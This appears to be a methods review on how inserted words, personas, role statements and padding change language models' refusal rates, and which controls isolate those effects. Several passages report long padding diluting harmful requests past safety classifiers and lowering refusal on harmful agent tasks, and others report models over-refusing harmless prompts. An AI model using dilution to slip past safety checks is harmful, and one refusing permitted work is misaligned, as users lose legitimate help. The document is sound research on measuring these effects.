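Zhang and colleagues applied the insertion procedure to single words. From 1,353 harmful prompts, they kept the 321 that Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, refused at most 80% of the time. Its average refusal rate on these was 39%. They compiled a list of 99 harm words from the categories of two safety benchmarks and inserted one word from it into each prompt, at the start, in the middle or at the end, changing nothing else. The model answered every version ten times, and it answered the unmodified prompts again in the same batch. Another model labelled a reply as a refusal if the assistant stated that it could not, would not or was not allowed to do what was asked.

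Over all 321 prompts, the refusal rate rose by 0.32 with the word at the start, 0.18 in the middle and 0.30 at the end. To check whether the model could tell that the word did not belong, the researchers asked it in a separate chat to name the accidentally inserted word. They then repeated the analysis on the prompts for which it did so with a probability above 0.90. In this subset, the refusal rate rose by 0.31 with the word at the start (55 prompts), 0.19 in the middle (105) and 0.33 at the end (267). Different prompts passed this filter at each position, so the unfiltered figures are a better guide to how much position matters.

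The rises of 10 to 49 points across eight models come from repeating this test with the word at the end of each of 130 prompts. These were the prompts that every model had answered in at least two of ten earlier runs. The table also shows results for the other two positions and the refusal rate for the unmodified prompts.

| Model | Unmodified | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
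| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.22 | +0.21 | +0.12 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.22 | +0.37 | +0.21 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.17 | +0.34 | +0.21 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.22 | +0.37 | +0.21 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.03 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.18 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.04 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.11 |

Only the smallest model's results at the start and in the middle are compatible with no effect. In every model, inserting text at the end had a larger effect than inserting it in the middle. A study of Qwen3.5-27B that tested only the middle would have found an effect less than half as large as the one at the end.

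The researchers also tested whether they could predict a word's effect in advance. They had scored tens of thousands of words by how far each shifted a model's activations in a direction linked to refusal. For each model, they drew 40 words from across the ranking and appended each word to new prompts that the model refused about half the time. They used 64 such prompts for Qwen3.5-4B and 32 for every other model, half of them harmless. In Qwen3.5-4B, words from the top 1% of the ranking raised refusal by 37 points. The rank correlation between a word's score and its effect (1 would be an exact match in order) was 0.92. In the other models it ranged from 0.54 to 0.96. Because the prompts were new, chance patterns in the prompts used for scoring can't explain this agreement.

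### When the inserted word becomes part of the request

The experiment with 99 words compares each modified prompt with the unmodified one, so the measured effect includes the effect of adding any stray word, which might, for example, make the prompt look garbled. In the experiment with 40 words, every word was a stray word at the end of the prompt, yet the average effects of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked words differed by 32 to 71 points, depending on the model. A general reaction to stray words can't produce these differences, but it could still account for part of the rise measured for each harm word. Separating that reaction from the effect of the harm word itself requires inserting harmless words as well, and Zhang and colleagues paired harm words with neutral ones in some of their other tests.

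One of those tests has a different problem, which is that the added word may have changed the request. The test added one of ten words, mostly sexual terms and slurs, to the end of 20 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused. The refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than with neutral words. In 98.6% of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. That is a reasonable reading, since someone who asks for a description of a hotel and ends the message with "pornographic" may well want a pornographic description.

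The insertion did cause these refusals, but by changing the request. Zhang and colleagues write that a single word can change refusal "without changing what the request asks for", but their own count is evidence against this. The model can name the odd word in a separate chat, but that doesn't settle whether the word changed the request, because the model learns from the question in that chat that a word got in by accident, and the original prompt doesn't include that information.

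The 98.6% applies to refusals of harmless prompts, and the paper gives no such figure for the 321 harmful ones. The word may have a weaker effect in the middle of a prompt because the model often reads it as an instruction, and instructions are less likely to appear mid-sentence. Or the model may give more weight to the beginning and end of a prompt.

A researcher can reduce the problem by putting the word where it fits naturally in the text. In the hospital notes, "(fentanyl)" describes what the patient took, and the request for a summary stays the same. She can also have a judge read the replies from both arms, answers as well as refusals, and record how the model seems to have understood the request. The replacements that two judges accepted are better evidence than the stray words for the narrower claim that wording matters when the request stays the same.

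### Which prompts to use as hosts

In the invented example, the model never refuses the surgery note and always refuses the suicide note, with or without the drug name. The drug name therefore has no measured effect on either note, and including them lowers the average effect from 27.5 points to 14.

Researchers call the loss of an effect at very low refusal rates a floor effect, and at very high rates a ceiling effect. A simple model shows how both arise. Suppose the inserted text adds the same amount $b$ to the log-odds of refusal for every host prompt, where $p_i(1)$ and $p_i(0)$ are the chances of refusal with and without the text:

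$$\log\frac{p_i(1)}{1-p_i(1)} = \log\frac{p_i(0)}{1-p_i(0)} + b.$$

With $b = 1$, a refusal rate of 50% rises to 73%, a rate of 0.5% rises to 1.3%, and a rate of 95% rises to 98%. The same influence on the model therefore looks large on borderline prompts and negligible on others.

Which of two models appears more sensitive to an inserted word can depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or in odds. In the table above, a word at the end raised refusal by 49 points in Qwen3.5-27B, from a baseline of 22%, and by 29 points in Llama-3.2-3B, from a baseline of 3%. The odds of refusal, calculated from these averages, rose about 9-fold in the Qwen model and about 15-fold in the Llama model. A study should therefore report the baseline rates along with the differences.

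Baseline refusal rates also vary widely among current models. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) added user biographies to prompts on political topics. On the first attempt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 29.7% of the prompts, Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. The same host prompts can therefore be borderline for one model and rarely refused by another, though these rates don't show how much the biographies contributed.

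Many researchers choose borderline prompts because effects are easiest to see on them. In an early insertion study, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) put user biographies before requests to GPT-3.5 and kept only the requests that the model refused for at least one but not all of 22 trial biographies. An effect measured on such requests is weak evidence about ordinary ones. To estimate how often a feature causes refusals in practice, researchers would draw host prompts at random from real use and accept that most will show no change.

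Selecting host prompts by whether the model refused them before can also create a false effect, just as resending refused prompts can seem to lower refusal. If a researcher keeps the prompts that the model answered in one trial run and records their baseline refusal rate as zero, running them again unchanged will seem to raise refusal. Zhang and colleagues avoided this error by generating new replies to the unmodified prompts.

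Testing whether inserted text causes over-refusal requires harmless host prompts. The 321 prompts were harmful, so developers would want the model to refuse them anyway, and the rise in refusals for these prompts doesn't measure over-refusal.

### Personas in classification tasks

Researchers have also inserted descriptions of people. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, 16 open-weight models judged whether one sentence followed from another, how polite a text was, and how offensive it was. Each prompt asked how a certain kind of person would classify the text, using one of 15 personas such as "a Black person", "a Muslim person" and "an able-bodied person". Nine templates combined three phrasings with three answer formats: a free answer, a label only, and a forced choice between labels. To limit expense, the researchers drew ten random combinations of persona and template for each text, which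 gave about 127,000 prompts per model.

The models refused 14.7% of the prompts about offensiveness, 5.6% of those about politeness and 1.4% of those about whether one sentence followed from another. The study also compared the offensiveness prompts with versions that had no persona. The refusal rate was higher with a persona by 17.3 percentage points in Qwen1.5-32B and by 13.2 in Gemma2-9B. Without a persona, each of these two models refused at most a handful of prompts. In Llama2-13B the rate rose from about 75% to 87%, and the increase may have been limited because the rate was already high.

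The researchers then fitted a logistic regression with persona, template, task and model as predictors. This method can mislead in a corpus, but here the researchers had assigned the personas and templates at random, so neither could stand in for some other property of the text. Compared with "an atheist person", the coefficient was 2.62 for "a Black person" (about 14 times the odds of refusal), 2.18 for "a White person", 1.31 for "a Muslim person" and −0.06 for "a man". Random assignment doesn't prevent floor effects, however. Qwen2.5-32B refused nothing on any task, and no finite coefficient fits a refusal rate of zero, so its coefficient of −19.34 reflects the fitting procedure.

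The comparison between prompts with and without a persona has a flaw like the one in the harm-word experiments. Without a persona, the task is to classify a text as offensive or not, but with one, it is to judge whether a Black person would classify the text as offensive. The model may refuse the second task because it involves guessing the opinion of a whole group, which the first does not. Comparisons between personas are safer because the task stays the same and only the description of the person changes.

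Part of the difference could also come from how the study counted refusals. It searched for set phrases at the start of a reply, including "no,". Some persona templates begin "Would a", so a model could answer "No, she would not" and be counted as refusing. The version without a persona gives a model little reason to begin with "no,". The researchers did not check the labels by hand, so the size of this error is unknown.

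The answer format also mattered more than the averages suggest. Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that allowed a free answer. Free-answer prompts were about a third of its offensiveness prompts, so they account for roughly 99% of its refusals on that task. The same calculation gives 99% for Qwen1.5-32B. These two models refused often only when a prompt combined a persona with a free answer. The study ranks prompt wording as the least important of its four factors, but that ranking averages over all models, and the regression has no term for combinations of factors. A researcher who tested Gemma2-9B with only label-only prompts would have concluded that personas have almost no effect on refusals.

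### Biographies and statements of role

Li and colleagues gave each identity five biographies, which GPT-3.5 itself had written. To see how much the choice of biographies mattered, they compared two sets written for the same ethnic group. Refusal of requests for restricted information differed significantly between the sets. With only one set per group, the researchers could have mistaken this variation for an effect of ethnicity. The biographies also differed in unintended ways. Women's biographies mentioned their gender while men's did not, and Asian Americans' biographies named the country their family had come from.

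Their result for political views is harder to attribute to such accidents. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of right-leaning requests from liberal personas and 44% from conservative ones. It refused 40% of left-leaning requests from liberal personas and 68% from conservative ones. If the liberal biographies had just been odder or longer, they would probably have raised refusal rates for both kinds of request.

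An intermediate arm can show how much of an effect comes from having a biography at all. Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, gave AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, the same tasks in three arms. The first had no biography. The second had a few sentences about working as a project coordinator, reading and watching films. The third added "I have a mental health condition" to that biography. On harmless tasks, GPT-5.2's average completion score was 62.3% without a biography, 55.7% with the ordinary one and 51.9% with the disclosure. Refusals on harmless tasks also increased. Comparing only the first and third arms would attribute the whole 10.4-point fall to the disclosure, although the ordinary biography alone lowered the score by 6.6 points. Yildirim cautions that the further effect of the disclosure was modest and did not always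 survive correction for multiple tests. No arm added a harmless sentence in place of the disclosure, so the extra length could also account for some of that further effect.

Li and colleagues call their setup artificial because people rarely introduce themselves at length before asking a question. A stray harm word at the end of a prompt is even less natural. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic setup in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They tested four small models that a court could run on its own computers. One of their inserted texts, which introduces the user as legal counsel at a national supreme court, is adapted from prompts used at such a court. The prompts they added text to included 1,000 harmless benchmark prompts and 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss criminal judgments, from which the models had to extract the key information.

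On the English versions of these paragraphs, the statement of role raised Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate from 18.8% to 69.0%. The rise was only 11 points on the French versions and 3 on the German ones, so the result didn't transfer between languages even though both the inserted text and the paragraphs were realistic. Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 refused at most 0.5% of the paragraphs in every condition, so the statement did no visible harm to them on this task. This doesn't show that they ignore it, since it raised Gemma 4's refusal rate from 10.7% to 21.8% on the English benchmark prompts.

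Each model answered each version once, at temperature zero, so every host prompt gave a pair of yes-or-no results. The researchers compared the pairs with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts whose result changed. If the statement had no effect, about as many prompts should switch from refusal to answer as from answer to refusal. For Llama 3.1 8B, more prompts switched to refusal than to answer in all three languages, by a larger margin than chance could explain.

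The researchers added the statement to every host prompt, whatever its content, whereas the students in the cyber-defence competition chose when to mention their authorization. Refusal still rose in several models. Because paraphrases of the statement also raised refusal, the researchers conclude that the claim of authority itself is responsible, "rather than the surface form of the prompt". But in Apertus, one of the four models, a paraphrase of the supreme-court statement increased refusals in one category from 29 to 55 out of 200, so the surface form mattered there. Every paraphrase also kept the claim of authority, and no arm of the experiment opened with an irrelevant sentence of similar length, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise any opening sentence would have caused.

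## Length-matched random text as a control

Inserting a sentence into a prompt can change how often a model refuses simply because it adds text. To measure that effect, a researcher can replace the sentence with meaningless text of the same length. If the model refuses just as often with the meaningless text, the experiment gives no reason to think that the sentence's meaning mattered. Researchers measure length in tokens, the units a model reads and writes, which are usually short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks.

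### What an insertion changes besides content

Any inserted sentence makes the prompt longer and moves the request further from the start of the prompt or from the model's reply, depending on whether the sentence comes before or after the request. The sentence may also look out of place, and a model may respond differently to a prompt that looks corrupted or manipulated.

The control text has to go exactly where the target text went, because position alone can change what a model does, and the direction of the change varies between models. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models had to work out what was missing from a document. Three models did worse on poems and number sequences when the instructions came after the document instead of before it, but not on changes to computer code. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) moved a block of 160 writing rules from the system prompt, which holds the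 developer's instructions, to the user's message. Claude Haiku 4.5 then followed the rules 6.6 percentage points more often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed them 8.7 points less often. Neither test measured refusal of harmful requests.

Extra text can also hide a harmful request from a safety classifier, a separate program that screens text for unsafe content. *LongGuard* (2026) tested such classifiers on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 tokens. Adding harmless text reduced the share of unsafe inputs they caught from 76% to 25%, while repeating the unsafe text reduced it only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss therefore came from dilution (the unsafe content was a smaller part of the input), and the rest from length itself.

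### Padding and refusal in agents

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how refusal changes as a prompt gets longer. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks for AI agents with simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which include step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool to use, so that lack of skill would not explain failures. They added 1,000 to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text on the topic of the task, or descriptions of other tasks that the agent was told to ignore.

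With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. The paper's abstract gives its rate at 200,000 tokens as about 10%, but the results section describes it as "half as high" as before, which would be about 40%. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often with up to 50,000 tokens of padding and more often near its 128,000-token limit. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length.

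No standard correction for length could fit all of these models. Even within one model, refusals don't always rise with length, since GPT-4.1-nano refused less at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000. Without a control, a researcher who added 200,000 tokens of court records to the same tasks might have attributed a 35-point rise in GPT-4.1-nano's refusals to the records, though random tokens also produce that rise.

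Grok 4 Fast's score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not mean that it was carrying out more harmful tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals, and a model may refuse because it can no longer follow the task.

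The reported refusal trends come from random padding, so they don't separate the effect of length from that of reading gibberish. The comparison of padding types uses task scores instead of refusals. On harmful tasks with padding of equal length, GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with fiction, followed by text on the topic, random tokens and other task descriptions, so the kind of text mattered too. Padding after the task lowered scores faster than padding before it in both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast.

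### Newer models and shorter texts

The closest later studies used coherent filler or measured a different kind of refusal. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the pieces of a harmful request through up to 64,000 tokens of filler taken from books. The model had to find the pieces and work out the request they formed. More filler can make that harder, so a lower refusal rate in a longer text could mean only that the model had not recognised the request as harmful.

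Eliav found that models declined to answer harmless questions far more often as the text they read grew longer. The models read a fictional reference work of increasing length and were then asked whether a false statement about it was right. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 0% of these questions at 2,000 tokens and 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from under 1% to 25%. Safety training probably doesn't explain the increase, since nothing in the questions was dangerous. A study that counted every failure to answer as a refusal would still find a large effect of length.

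Most insertions in refusal experiments are only a few words or sentences long, and length seems to matter much less at that scale. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) added irrelevant sentences to each item in a set of tasks, lengthening it from about 136 to 326 tokens, and success rates stayed broadly similar. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that, among requests to make hateful texts less toxic, the texts in wrongly refused requests were about as long as the rest. The second result is from a corpus, so confounding could hide an effect of length.

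Short random text can change a model's behaviour. *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts* (2026) added strings such as "askfjiwubrc" to requests such as "Name 10 African countries", and Gemma 3's answers became more varied. A dozen extra tokens hardly lengthen a prompt, so the change probably came from the oddity of the string. Random text therefore mainly controls for the presence of something that doesn't belong when the insertion is short.

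### Subtracting the effect of random text

The calculation needs three arms for each host prompt: the original, the version with the target text and the version with random text. Let $p_i(0)$, $p_i(T)$ and $p_i(R)$ be the refusal rates in these arms for host prompt $i$. The content effect is the change from the target text minus the change from the random text:

$$c_i = \left[p_i(T) - p_i(0)\right] - \left[p_i(R) - p_i(0)\right] = p_i(T) - p_i(R).$$

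Suppose a model refuses to summarise 40% of a hospital's overdose notes. When the prompt also states that the user is the treating physician, it refuses 60%, an increase of 20 points. When the same number of random tokens replaces that statement, it refuses 55%. The statement's content then accounts for only 5 of the 20 points, and adding almost any text of that length would account for the other 15.

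The original prompt drops out of the equation, so one could calculate $c_i$ without it. Running it is still useful because it shows how much the random text alone changes the refusal rate. In this example, meaningless tokens raise the rate by 15 points, so the control itself may be provoking refusals.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, applied the same subtraction to activations instead of refusal rates. The study is about few-shot prompting, in which a prompt contains several solved examples before the question. These examples make a prompt five to eight times longer. To measure how far they move a model's activations, Ovcharov compared the activations at the point where the model gives its answer, with and without the examples:

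$$\text{shift} = 1 - \cos(\mathbf{h}_{\text{without}}, \mathbf{h}_{\text{with}}),$$

where each $\mathbf{h}$ is a list of activations and the cosine equals 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. He then replaced the examples with random text of the same length and measured the shift again.

| Model | Shift with examples | Shift with random text | Difference | Random-text shift as a share of the total |
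|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.319 | 0.252 | 0.067 | 79% |
| DeepSeek R1 14B | 0.295 | 0.179 | 0.116 | 61% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.325 | 0.106 | 0.219 | 33% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 0.610 | 0.087 | 0.523 | 14% |

Examples moved Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B by almost the same amount, but length-matched random text moved Llama more than twice as far as Qwen. Without this control, the two models would look alike.

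In the paper's table, length accounts for 11% to 79% of the shift across the twelve models. The share is below 23% in half of the models, so random text usually reproduced only a small part of the shift. The abstract gives the range as 40% to 79%, but only three models reach 40%.

Ovcharov also reports that models with a larger difference gained more accuracy from the examples on a news-classification task. Across ten models, the rank correlation was 0.65, which is barely significant ($p = 0.043$). Ovcharov gives the correlation without Granite as 0.50, but recalculating it from the paper's table gives 0.86. The correlation rises because Granite has by far the largest difference and only a middling gain. Dropping Llama instead lowers it to 0.51, which is not significant for nine models. By either calculation, the result depends heavily on which models were included.

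Subtracting these shifts is also a problem because they measure distance and ignore direction. Someone who walks 3 km north and someone who walks 4 km east from the same place have travelled distances that differ by 1 km, but end up 5 km apart. Similarly, examples and random text could move Llama's activations by similar amounts in quite different directions. The small difference of 0.067 therefore doesn't prove that Llama's activations barely responded to the content of the examples. Subtracting refusal rates avoids this problem because they can only go up or down.

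### Constructing the random text

1. Count the tokens in the target text with the tokenizer of the model under test. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different models use different ones. Eliav found that real token counts were 1.1 to 1.6 times a common estimate, depending on the provider. Some providers that keep their tokenizer private offer a service that counts tokens.
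2. Draw the same number of tokens at random from the tokenizer's vocabulary, leaving out special markers such as those that separate turns in a conversation. Turn the tokens into text and count again, because neighbouring fragments can merge when the tokenizer reads them back.
3. Remove harm words, using a list fixed before the experiment, because even one can raise refusal. If one token in 500 belonged to such a word, a random text of 25 tokens would contain at least one about 5% of the time.
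4. Put the random text in the same position as the target text, with the same line breaks, quotation marks and headings. Otherwise the formatting differs between the arms, and its effect will look like an effect of content.
5. Repeat the draw to get several random texts, and use each one with a range of host prompts.
6. Report the refusal rate for every random text as well as the average.

Hadeliya and colleagues generated their random padding with one fixed seed and used it for every model. They adjusted the length only for DeepSeek-V3.1 and warn that the token counts for other models may be off. A stream of 200,000 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 200,000 contains about 63% of the vocabulary, so without screening it will almost certainly include many harm words. The printed sample of the padding also contains the label "RANDOM TOKEN STREAM", which the samples of fiction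 and topical text lack.

### Random text that provokes refusal

Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, shows that a random control could be badly misleading with a current model. He was testing Claude Fable 5.1 for a watermark, a hidden statistical signal in the text a model produces. His prompts asked the model to complete a sentence such as "I ate" with some meaningless text and the name of a fruit. The request was harmless, but how often the model refused it depended on the meaningless text.

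| Meaningless text in the sentence | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Four nonsense words, such as "zorp blen kwid tral" | 11.4% |
| 25 digits separated by spaces | 0.1% |
| 28 digits separated by spaces | 47.9% |
| 28 digits separated by spaces, different numbers | 96% |
| 40 digits separated by spaces | 43.8% |
| The same 40 digits without spaces | 0% |

Length can't explain this pattern. Going from 25 to 28 digits raised the refusal rate from almost nothing to nearly half, and 40 digits caused no more refusals than 28. The prompts with spaces also told the model to write the digits together in its answer, so the last two rows differ in more than spacing. But that instruction was the same for 25 and 28 digits, so it can't explain the jump between them.

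Refusals also varied with the particular number used. In the main run, Desyatirikov used nine 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit, and first-round refusals ranged from 78 for one number to 177 for another. A researcher who used only one of them as random text could have got a very different estimate by picking another.

The refused requests came back with no text and a code that put them in the category "cyber". This suggests that a safety classifier blocked the prompt before the model answered, although Desyatirikov could not confirm it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not refuse any prompts of the same kinds. Random text that triggers no refusals in one model may therefore be useless as a control for another. Hadeliya and colleagues could not separate filters from model behaviour either, because they accessed every model through a provider's service.

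A random-text control that itself triggers refusals can reverse the apparent sign of an effect. If a target text raises refusal by 30 points and random digits of the same length raise it by 45, the estimated content effect is −15 points. The model refuses the target text less often than the digits, but this doesn't show that the target's content makes the model more willing to answer, because the digits triggered a reaction that the target text may not. When random text clearly changes the refusal rate, a researcher needs a second comparison, with coherent neutral text, before attributing the change to length.

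### When effects do not add up

Subtraction assumes that the change in refusal rate is the effect of adding any text plus the effect of the target text's content. This can fail even if the random text provokes no special reaction. Suppose a model refuses a host prompt half the time, adding any text of a certain length raises the log-odds of refusal by 2, and the target text's content raises them by another 1. The refusal rate is then 88% with random text and 95% with the target text, so subtraction gives a content effect of 7 points. Without the effect of length, the same content would raise the rate from 50% to 73%, or 23 points.

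Both figures are correct, but the 7 points measure what the content adds to a prompt that already contains text of this length, while the 23 points describe an insertion that nobody can make. This is another ceiling effect, so host prompts need intermediate refusal rates with the random text inserted as well as in their original form.

A researcher can test whether the content effect depends on length by measuring it at two lengths. She takes the arms with target text and random text, and makes a second pair by adding the same long filler to both. If $T$ and $R$ are the short versions and $T^+$ and $R^+$ the ones with filler, she calculates

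$$D = \left[p(T^+) - p(R^+)\right] - \left[p(T) - p(R)\right].$$

A value of $D$ near zero means the content effect is about the same at both lengths. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to study how often agents complete a task safely. A safety rule was either stated explicitly or left for the agent to find in earlier conversation, and the conversation was either short or long. The study concludes that longer histories make it harder for agents to apply a rule stated earlier, so the effects of how the rule was given and how long the conversation was did not simply add.

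For refusal, a $D$ near zero would not show that random text is a fair comparison. If random tokens make refusal more likely by the same amount at both lengths, that effect appears in both brackets and cancels out.

### Shuffled words and whitespace

Random tokens differ from a real sentence in vocabulary, word frequency and grammar as well as in meaning. Ovcharov acknowledges this and suggests shuffled examples as a finer control. Shuffling the words of the target text keeps its vocabulary and removes most of its grammar. With $S$ for the shuffled version, a researcher can split the total change into three parts:

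$$p(T) - p(0) = \left[p(T) - p(S)\right] + \left[p(S) - p(R)\right] + \left[p(R) - p(0)\right].$$

Suppose the refusal rate is 40% for the original prompt, 45% with random tokens added, 57% with the target sentence's words added in shuffled order, and 60% with the sentence intact. Random tokens add 5 points, using the sentence's words instead adds another 12, and putting them in order adds only 3. This would suggest that the model reacts mostly to the vocabulary and hardly at all to what the sentence states.

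Shuffling is most useful when the suspected feature is a statement, such as a claim of authorization. It can't test a single word, because shuffling leaves the word intact. Zhang and colleagues' harm words raised refusal without any sentence around them, so a shuffled text that contains such words would probably raise refusal too. In a study of vocabulary, subtracting the shuffled text's effect would remove the effect the study is meant to measure.

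A shuffled sentence may also remain understandable. *Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) shuffles training text by amounts ranging from small local changes to a completely random order. One of its lightly shuffled sentences is "robot the paints cat the", and most readers can guess what it means. In other cases, shuffling changes the meaning. If a prompt includes "I do not want to hurt anyone", moving "not" to the end could leave something close to a threat. Several shuffles of each text are therefore safer than one, and each needs a new token count because capital letters and spaces affect how a tokenizer splits words.

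Whitespace is a simple control that separates parts of the prompt without adding vocabulary, but it doesn't imitate the presence of unrelated words. Many tokenizers also combine a run of spaces into one token, so a gap that looks long on the screen may add only a few tokens.

Long stretches of whitespace can lower a model's accuracy more than ordinary text does. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put 30,000 whitespace tokens between the two parts of multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1 point and Claude 3.5's by 68 points. In an example with 25,000 spaces, a model wrote that it could not determine the answer to a simple sum, although it had just repeated all the numbers it needed. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) compared whitespace with other filler in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B.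 At about 4,000 tokens, whitespace lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 59% to 36%, while visible neutral filler lowered it only to 57.5%. At about 2,000 tokens, whitespace had no such effect.

With an open-weight model, a researcher can also keep the added tokens but stop the model from attending to them, which removes their content without moving the rest of the prompt. This does not cleanly measure the effect of length either. When Liu tested whether the same small model could find a number in 32,000 tokens of text, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points, while leaving it visible did not lower it.

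## Neutral and inert controls

If a model refuses more often with a target sentence than with random tokens, the reason could be the sentence's topic, or just that it is grammatical and makes sense. Neutral text helps distinguish these explanations because it is meaningful but harmless, and matches the target's length, form and position. In studies that change words already in the prompt, the equivalent is an inert edit, a change of the same kind and size made where it should not affect refusal.

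### From unrelated text to the target

Suppose doctors ask a model to summarise hospital notes, and some also ask how much fentanyl would have killed the patient. To find out which features of that question cause refusals, a researcher inserts a series of sentences into the same requests, each more like the fentanyl question than the last. The refusal rates in this example are invented.

| Inserted text | Example | Refusal rate |
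|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 10% |
| Random tokens | | 14% |
| Unrelated coherent text | "The staff car park closes early on Sunday evenings in winter." | 12% |
| Harmless text on the same topic | "The patient's brother takes a daily tablet for high blood pressure." | 13% |
| The sensitive matter without a request | "The patient's brother died after taking fentanyl at home last year." | 31% |
| Target | "Please also state how much fentanyl would have killed this patient." | 58% |

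Replacing the random tokens with an unrelated sentence that makes sense lowers the refusal rate by 2 points. Changing the subject to medicine adds 1 point, mentioning fentanyl and a death adds 18, and asking for a lethal dose adds the last 27. With random tokens as the only control, the researcher would have found a 44-point effect and might have attributed all of it to the request, although 18 of those points come from mentioning a fentanyl death.

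Unlike the sentence that only mentions fentanyl, the target sentence both asks for something dangerous, the lethal dose, and gives the model a second task. Another arm with "Please also state how much the patient weighed when she arrived" would separate these two changes, since it adds a task but asks for nothing dangerous. The other sentences have peculiarities too, such as the brother's death being sad as well as drug-related. Using several sentences of each kind makes it less likely that one odd sentence decides the result.

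How narrowly to define "the same topic" depends on the claim. A sentence about blood pressure tablets controls for medicine in general, while one about morphine after surgery controls for opioids. Prompts on the same topic can also give a model different reasons to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to rewrite 32 prompts so that each kept its subject but invited a different kind of refusal, such as "I'm unable to" instead of "that would be harmful". It then steered Gemma 2 9B along a direction calculated from the activations for the rewritten prompts. Refusals that cited inability rose from 6 to 26 out of 50 harmful prompts. Some of the other rewrites produced no measurable change, possibly because the model refuses a clearly harmful request on safety grounds however it is phrased.

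The same approach would help with disclosures. In Yildirim's experiment, replacing "I have a mental health condition" with "I have a knee condition" would keep the form of the sentence and the topic of health, and change only the kind of condition.

### Harm words and neutral words

Zhang and colleagues matched harm words with neutral words of the same length, such as "bomb" with "garden" and "illegal" with "compass". The paired words aren't always the same part of speech ("illegal" is an adjective and "compass" a noun), but each is a single out-of-context word inserted at the same place in the prompt.

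The 37-point rise in refusal of harmless prompts (95% confidence interval 28.3 to 46.8) was measured with ten pairs of a harm word and a neutral word. The harm words had refusal rates between 25.5% and 57.5%. Nine of the neutral words had rates of at most 2%, so adding a stray word had almost no effect by itself on these prompts. The exception was "watercolor", at 9%, possibly because the model took it as a request for a painting and replied that it could not make one.

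The model usually treated the harm word as part of the request, and these neutral words don't control for that. If the model treats "garden" at the end of a prompt as part of the request too, it reads it as asking for something harmless. The 37 points therefore include the effect of requesting something different.

A harmless word can still affect refusal, so it is not always a neutral control. Zhang and colleagues also tested words for writing styles. Compared with a neutral word, "poetic" lowered refusal by 36 points on harmful prompts and by 45 points on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse. A researcher who used "poetic" as the neutral word would have overstated the effect of a harm word by about the same amounts.

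A scan of 71,583 words suggests that appending nearly any word to a prompt shifts the model's activations. On harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, 70% of words moved its activations away from refusal. On those it almost always answered, about 95% moved them towards refusal. These shifts are mostly small and do not necessarily change the reply, but they are a reason to compare a harm word with other words instead of with the unmodified prompt.

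### Replacing a word that should not matter

Inert edits likewise serve as controls for replacements. When Zhang and colleagues replaced a suspect word in refused harmless prompts, refusal fell by up to 28 points. Replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points, so rewording alone can't explain those falls.

In a second experiment, they used each model's own ranking of words to choose both the suspect word and its substitute, which was the candidate that the ranking linked least to refusal. They also tried a random substitute from the same candidates. For the inert edit, they replaced the word whose score was closest to zero. The table shows how far refusal fell, in percentage points.

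| Model | Suspect word, chosen synonym | Suspect word, random synonym | Inert word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 24.6 | 19.9 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.6 | 24.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.3 | 21.6 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.2 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 26.5 | 18.7 | 2.3 |
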